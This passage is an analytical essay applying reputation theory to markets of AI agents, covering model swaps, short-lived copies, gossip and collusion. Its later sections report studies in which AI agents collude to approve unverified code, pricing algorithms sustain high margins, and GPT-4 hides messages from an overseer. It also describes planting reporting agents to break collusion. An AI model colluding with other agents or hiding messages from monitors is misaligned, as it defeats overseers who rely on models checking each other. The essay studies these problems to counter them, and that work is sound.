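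Keeping a record of the operator's conduct fits what Tirole calls delegated exclusion. Car buyers do not know which workers built their car, so they judge the manufacturer, and the manufacturer dismisses careless workers. An operator could likewise withdraw a copy that cheats, provided the operator can tell from its logs which copy cheated.

Running more copies need not weaken the operator's incentive to keep its agents from cheating. Wolitzky describes a 1990 result by Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston about firms that meet in several identical markets at once. If everyone observes every action, the number of markets does not affect whether the firms can sustain cooperation, because the most a firm can gain by cheating grows in proportion to the most it can lose. By the same logic, an operator with 1,000 agents needs no more patience than an operator with one, as long as buyers hold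 any agent's cheating against all of them.

Sharing a name can even strengthen incentives to maintain quality. *The Benefit of Collective Reputation* (Neeman, Öry and Yu, 2016) compares two firms that sell under separate brands with two that share one. After a bad result, a firm with its own brand may give up on quality because buyers no longer trust it. A shared brand loses less trust, since the other firm may be competent. This helps when bad results reveal incompetence and buyers start with a low opinion of the brand, but only if the discount factor δ is not too high, because patient firms care more about the chance to free-ride on future investment. Agents that trade very often have a high δ, so they would probably lose this benefit.

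Judging strangers by their group can also divide a market. *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation* (2012) shows how such judgements can lead players to favour their own group. Agents that judged others by model version might come to favour their own version in the same way.

### Replacing a model overnight

An operator can replace the model behind an agent without changing anything a buyer sees. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) proposes agents deliberately designed to keep their identity, memory and unfinished work when their model changes. After the change, an agent's existing record describes how the old model behaved.

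Suppose an agent has completed 990 of 1,000 sales honestly, then switches to a new model that sends junk every time. Its lifetime average would not fall below 90 per cent until the 101st junk sale. A record of only the latest 20 sales, all honest before the switch, would fall below 90 per cent after three. If a developer updates a model that thousands of operators use, the records of all their agents that run on it become out of date at the same time.

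The opposite problem arises when an honest model replaces a dishonest one. In Tirole's analysis, buyers have only partial information about each agent's past, so they also judge agents by how the population has behaved. After a single period of widespread corruption, buyers distrust even newcomers who have done nothing wrong. Honesty then benefits newcomers too little, so those who would be honest if it were worthwhile cheat too. Corruption can therefore persist long after the original offenders have gone, and a brief crackdown does not reverse it.

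If each model version started with a new record, an honest replacement would not face this suspicion, but an operator could escape punishment by releasing a new version. It seems better to keep a permanent record for the operator and mark the date of each model change on it. Buyers could still hold past cheating against the operator, and could trade cautiously until the new model had a history of its own.

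A better reputation also gives an agent more opportunity to steal. In the model in *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026), buyers entrust more business to an agent with a better and longer record. The agent can at any point take part of that value and restart from a worse position. Reputation deters this only if rebuilding is slow or expensive. If business returns steadily over R months, the agent loses about R/2 months of honest earnings. A theft worth one month's earnings is therefore profitable if the agent can rebuild in less than two months. Gatta and colleagues add that requiring a deposit reduces the temptation but makes honest work more expensive, which can affect how much effort an agent puts in.

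### Fast trades and short lives

At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, an agent that trades once a second has a δ of about 0.999999998, so impatience would hardly ever stop it from cooperating.

Short lives can undo this, because δ also depends on a copy's chance of surviving to the next trade. If a copy makes ten trades on average, its δ is at most about 0.9, however fast it trades. If its operator starts it for a single job, its δ is zero.

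Replacing copies also weakens contagion, because a fresh copy has no memory of past defections. Suppose each copy continues after a trade with probability γ and is otherwise replaced. Under contagion, if a share x of agents defects in one period, the share in the next is γ(2x − x²). With γ = 0.9, the share of defectors at first grows by a factor of about 1.8 per period, instead of 2 without replacement, and levels off at 89 per cent. If copies average fewer than two trades, contagion dies out.

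A copy's short life matters less if the copy acts for an operator or goal that outlasts it. A copy that aims to maximise its operator's long-run profit should care about the operator's reputation even on its last trade, so the relevant discount factor δ is the operator's. A goal shared across copies could have the same effect. Tirole mentions models of firms in which later generations of workers punish earlier ones for behaving badly. It is an open question whether a language model gives enough weight to a future that only later copies will see.

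AI agents' clearest advantage is in communication. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board within days. If each agent traded once per second, gossip could spread a cheat's name through a population of a million in about 24 seconds. A shared log could be faster still, and a new copy of an agent could read it before its first trade.

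Messages can even undo anonymity. Sugaya and Wolitzky point out that two players could agree on a password when they first meet and use it to recognise each other later. Software could do this automatically with cryptographic keys, though neither passwords nor keys ensure that the messages are true.

### Enforcement can protect collusion

Whatever helps agents punish cheats could also help them punish agents that refuse to join in wrongdoing. Hammond and colleagues describe collusion as cooperation, usually secret, at the expense of others. They warn that many methods for keeping AI safe depend on AI systems not cooperating, for example when one model checks another's work. They also cite a study of German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two competitors rose by 28 per cent after stations adopted pricing algorithms.

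High prices do not prove that anyone is enforcing them. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copied a running market, forced one agent to cut its price in the copy, and compared how its rival behaved in the two versions. Only one of nine prompted language models punished the cut. The others mostly followed fixed rules that depended little on what their rival did.

Training made more of a difference. A small model trained against a rival that copied its prices learned to keep prices high but never learned to punish. The same model trained against a rival that undercut it learned to match price cuts. When each version played against a copy of itself, both could earn the same cartel profits, but only the second had a way to deter cheating, and it did so in only four of nine training runs.

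Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested what happens when one colluder leaves. Two agents checked each other's code and were allowed to approve it only after reading a complete log. The logs were always too large for their message channel, so every approval broke the rule, but the reward favoured approving. Once a pair had started colluding, Cahyono wiped one agent's memory, in effect replacing it with a newcomer.

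| | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining colluder's approvals, reward stopped | 73% | 99% | 56% |
| Newcomer's approvals, reward stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pairs colluding again within five rounds, reward continued | 50% | 100% | 87% |
| The same, with both memories wiped | 13% | 100% | 27% |

Without the reward, the newcomer's refusals ended the pair's collusion, and two of the three models became less willing to approve unverified work alongside the newcomer. With the reward, collusion usually returned, even when the newcomer was a different model. After the reward stopped, wiping both memories ended the collusion in every case. Fixing the channel so that complete logs could get through also ended it in every case.

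Memory and incentives kept this collusion going, and nothing in the experiment required agents to punish a partner that refused to collude. Cahyono's task and Tran and Yu's pricing game also involved only two agents at a time. Both show how collusion can persist between partners, but they do not show whether third parties would punish an agent that stops colluding.

The theorem on committed defectors suggests a way to disrupt such enforcement. Suppose that g = l = 1 and that 10,000 anonymous agents would all gain by ignoring one another's violations, but each could gain more by reporting its partner. An agent that always reports acts as a committed defector. If each agent has an independent 1 per cent chance of always reporting, the colluders can achieve at most about 8 per cent of the possible gain, however patient they are.

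An overseer who planted such agents would do better to keep their number unpredictable. If the colluders knew that there were exactly 100, Sugaya and Wolitzky's formula implies that very patient ones might still achieve about 98 per cent. The planted agents would also need to behave independently of the others, which may be difficult if every capable model has similar faults. Planted agents would be even more effective where a single report is enough to expose the whole group.

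Planted agents are much less effective if colluders can recognise them, because the colluders can blacklist them and continue colluding. It may not be difficult for colluders to hide their messages. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 sent a hidden message past an equally capable overseer 26 per cent of the time, more often than weaker models did. Planted agents also fail if the other agents share a harmful goal, since those agents have no reason to defect and their cooperation needs no enforcement.

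Overseers can use reputation too. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests that platforms keep a trust score for each agent, based on whether it has followed the rules, and restrict access for agents that collude. The platform could keep these scores private and hide agents' names from one another. That would make it harder for agents to punish a whistleblower, but would also stop honest agents from warning each other about a cheat.
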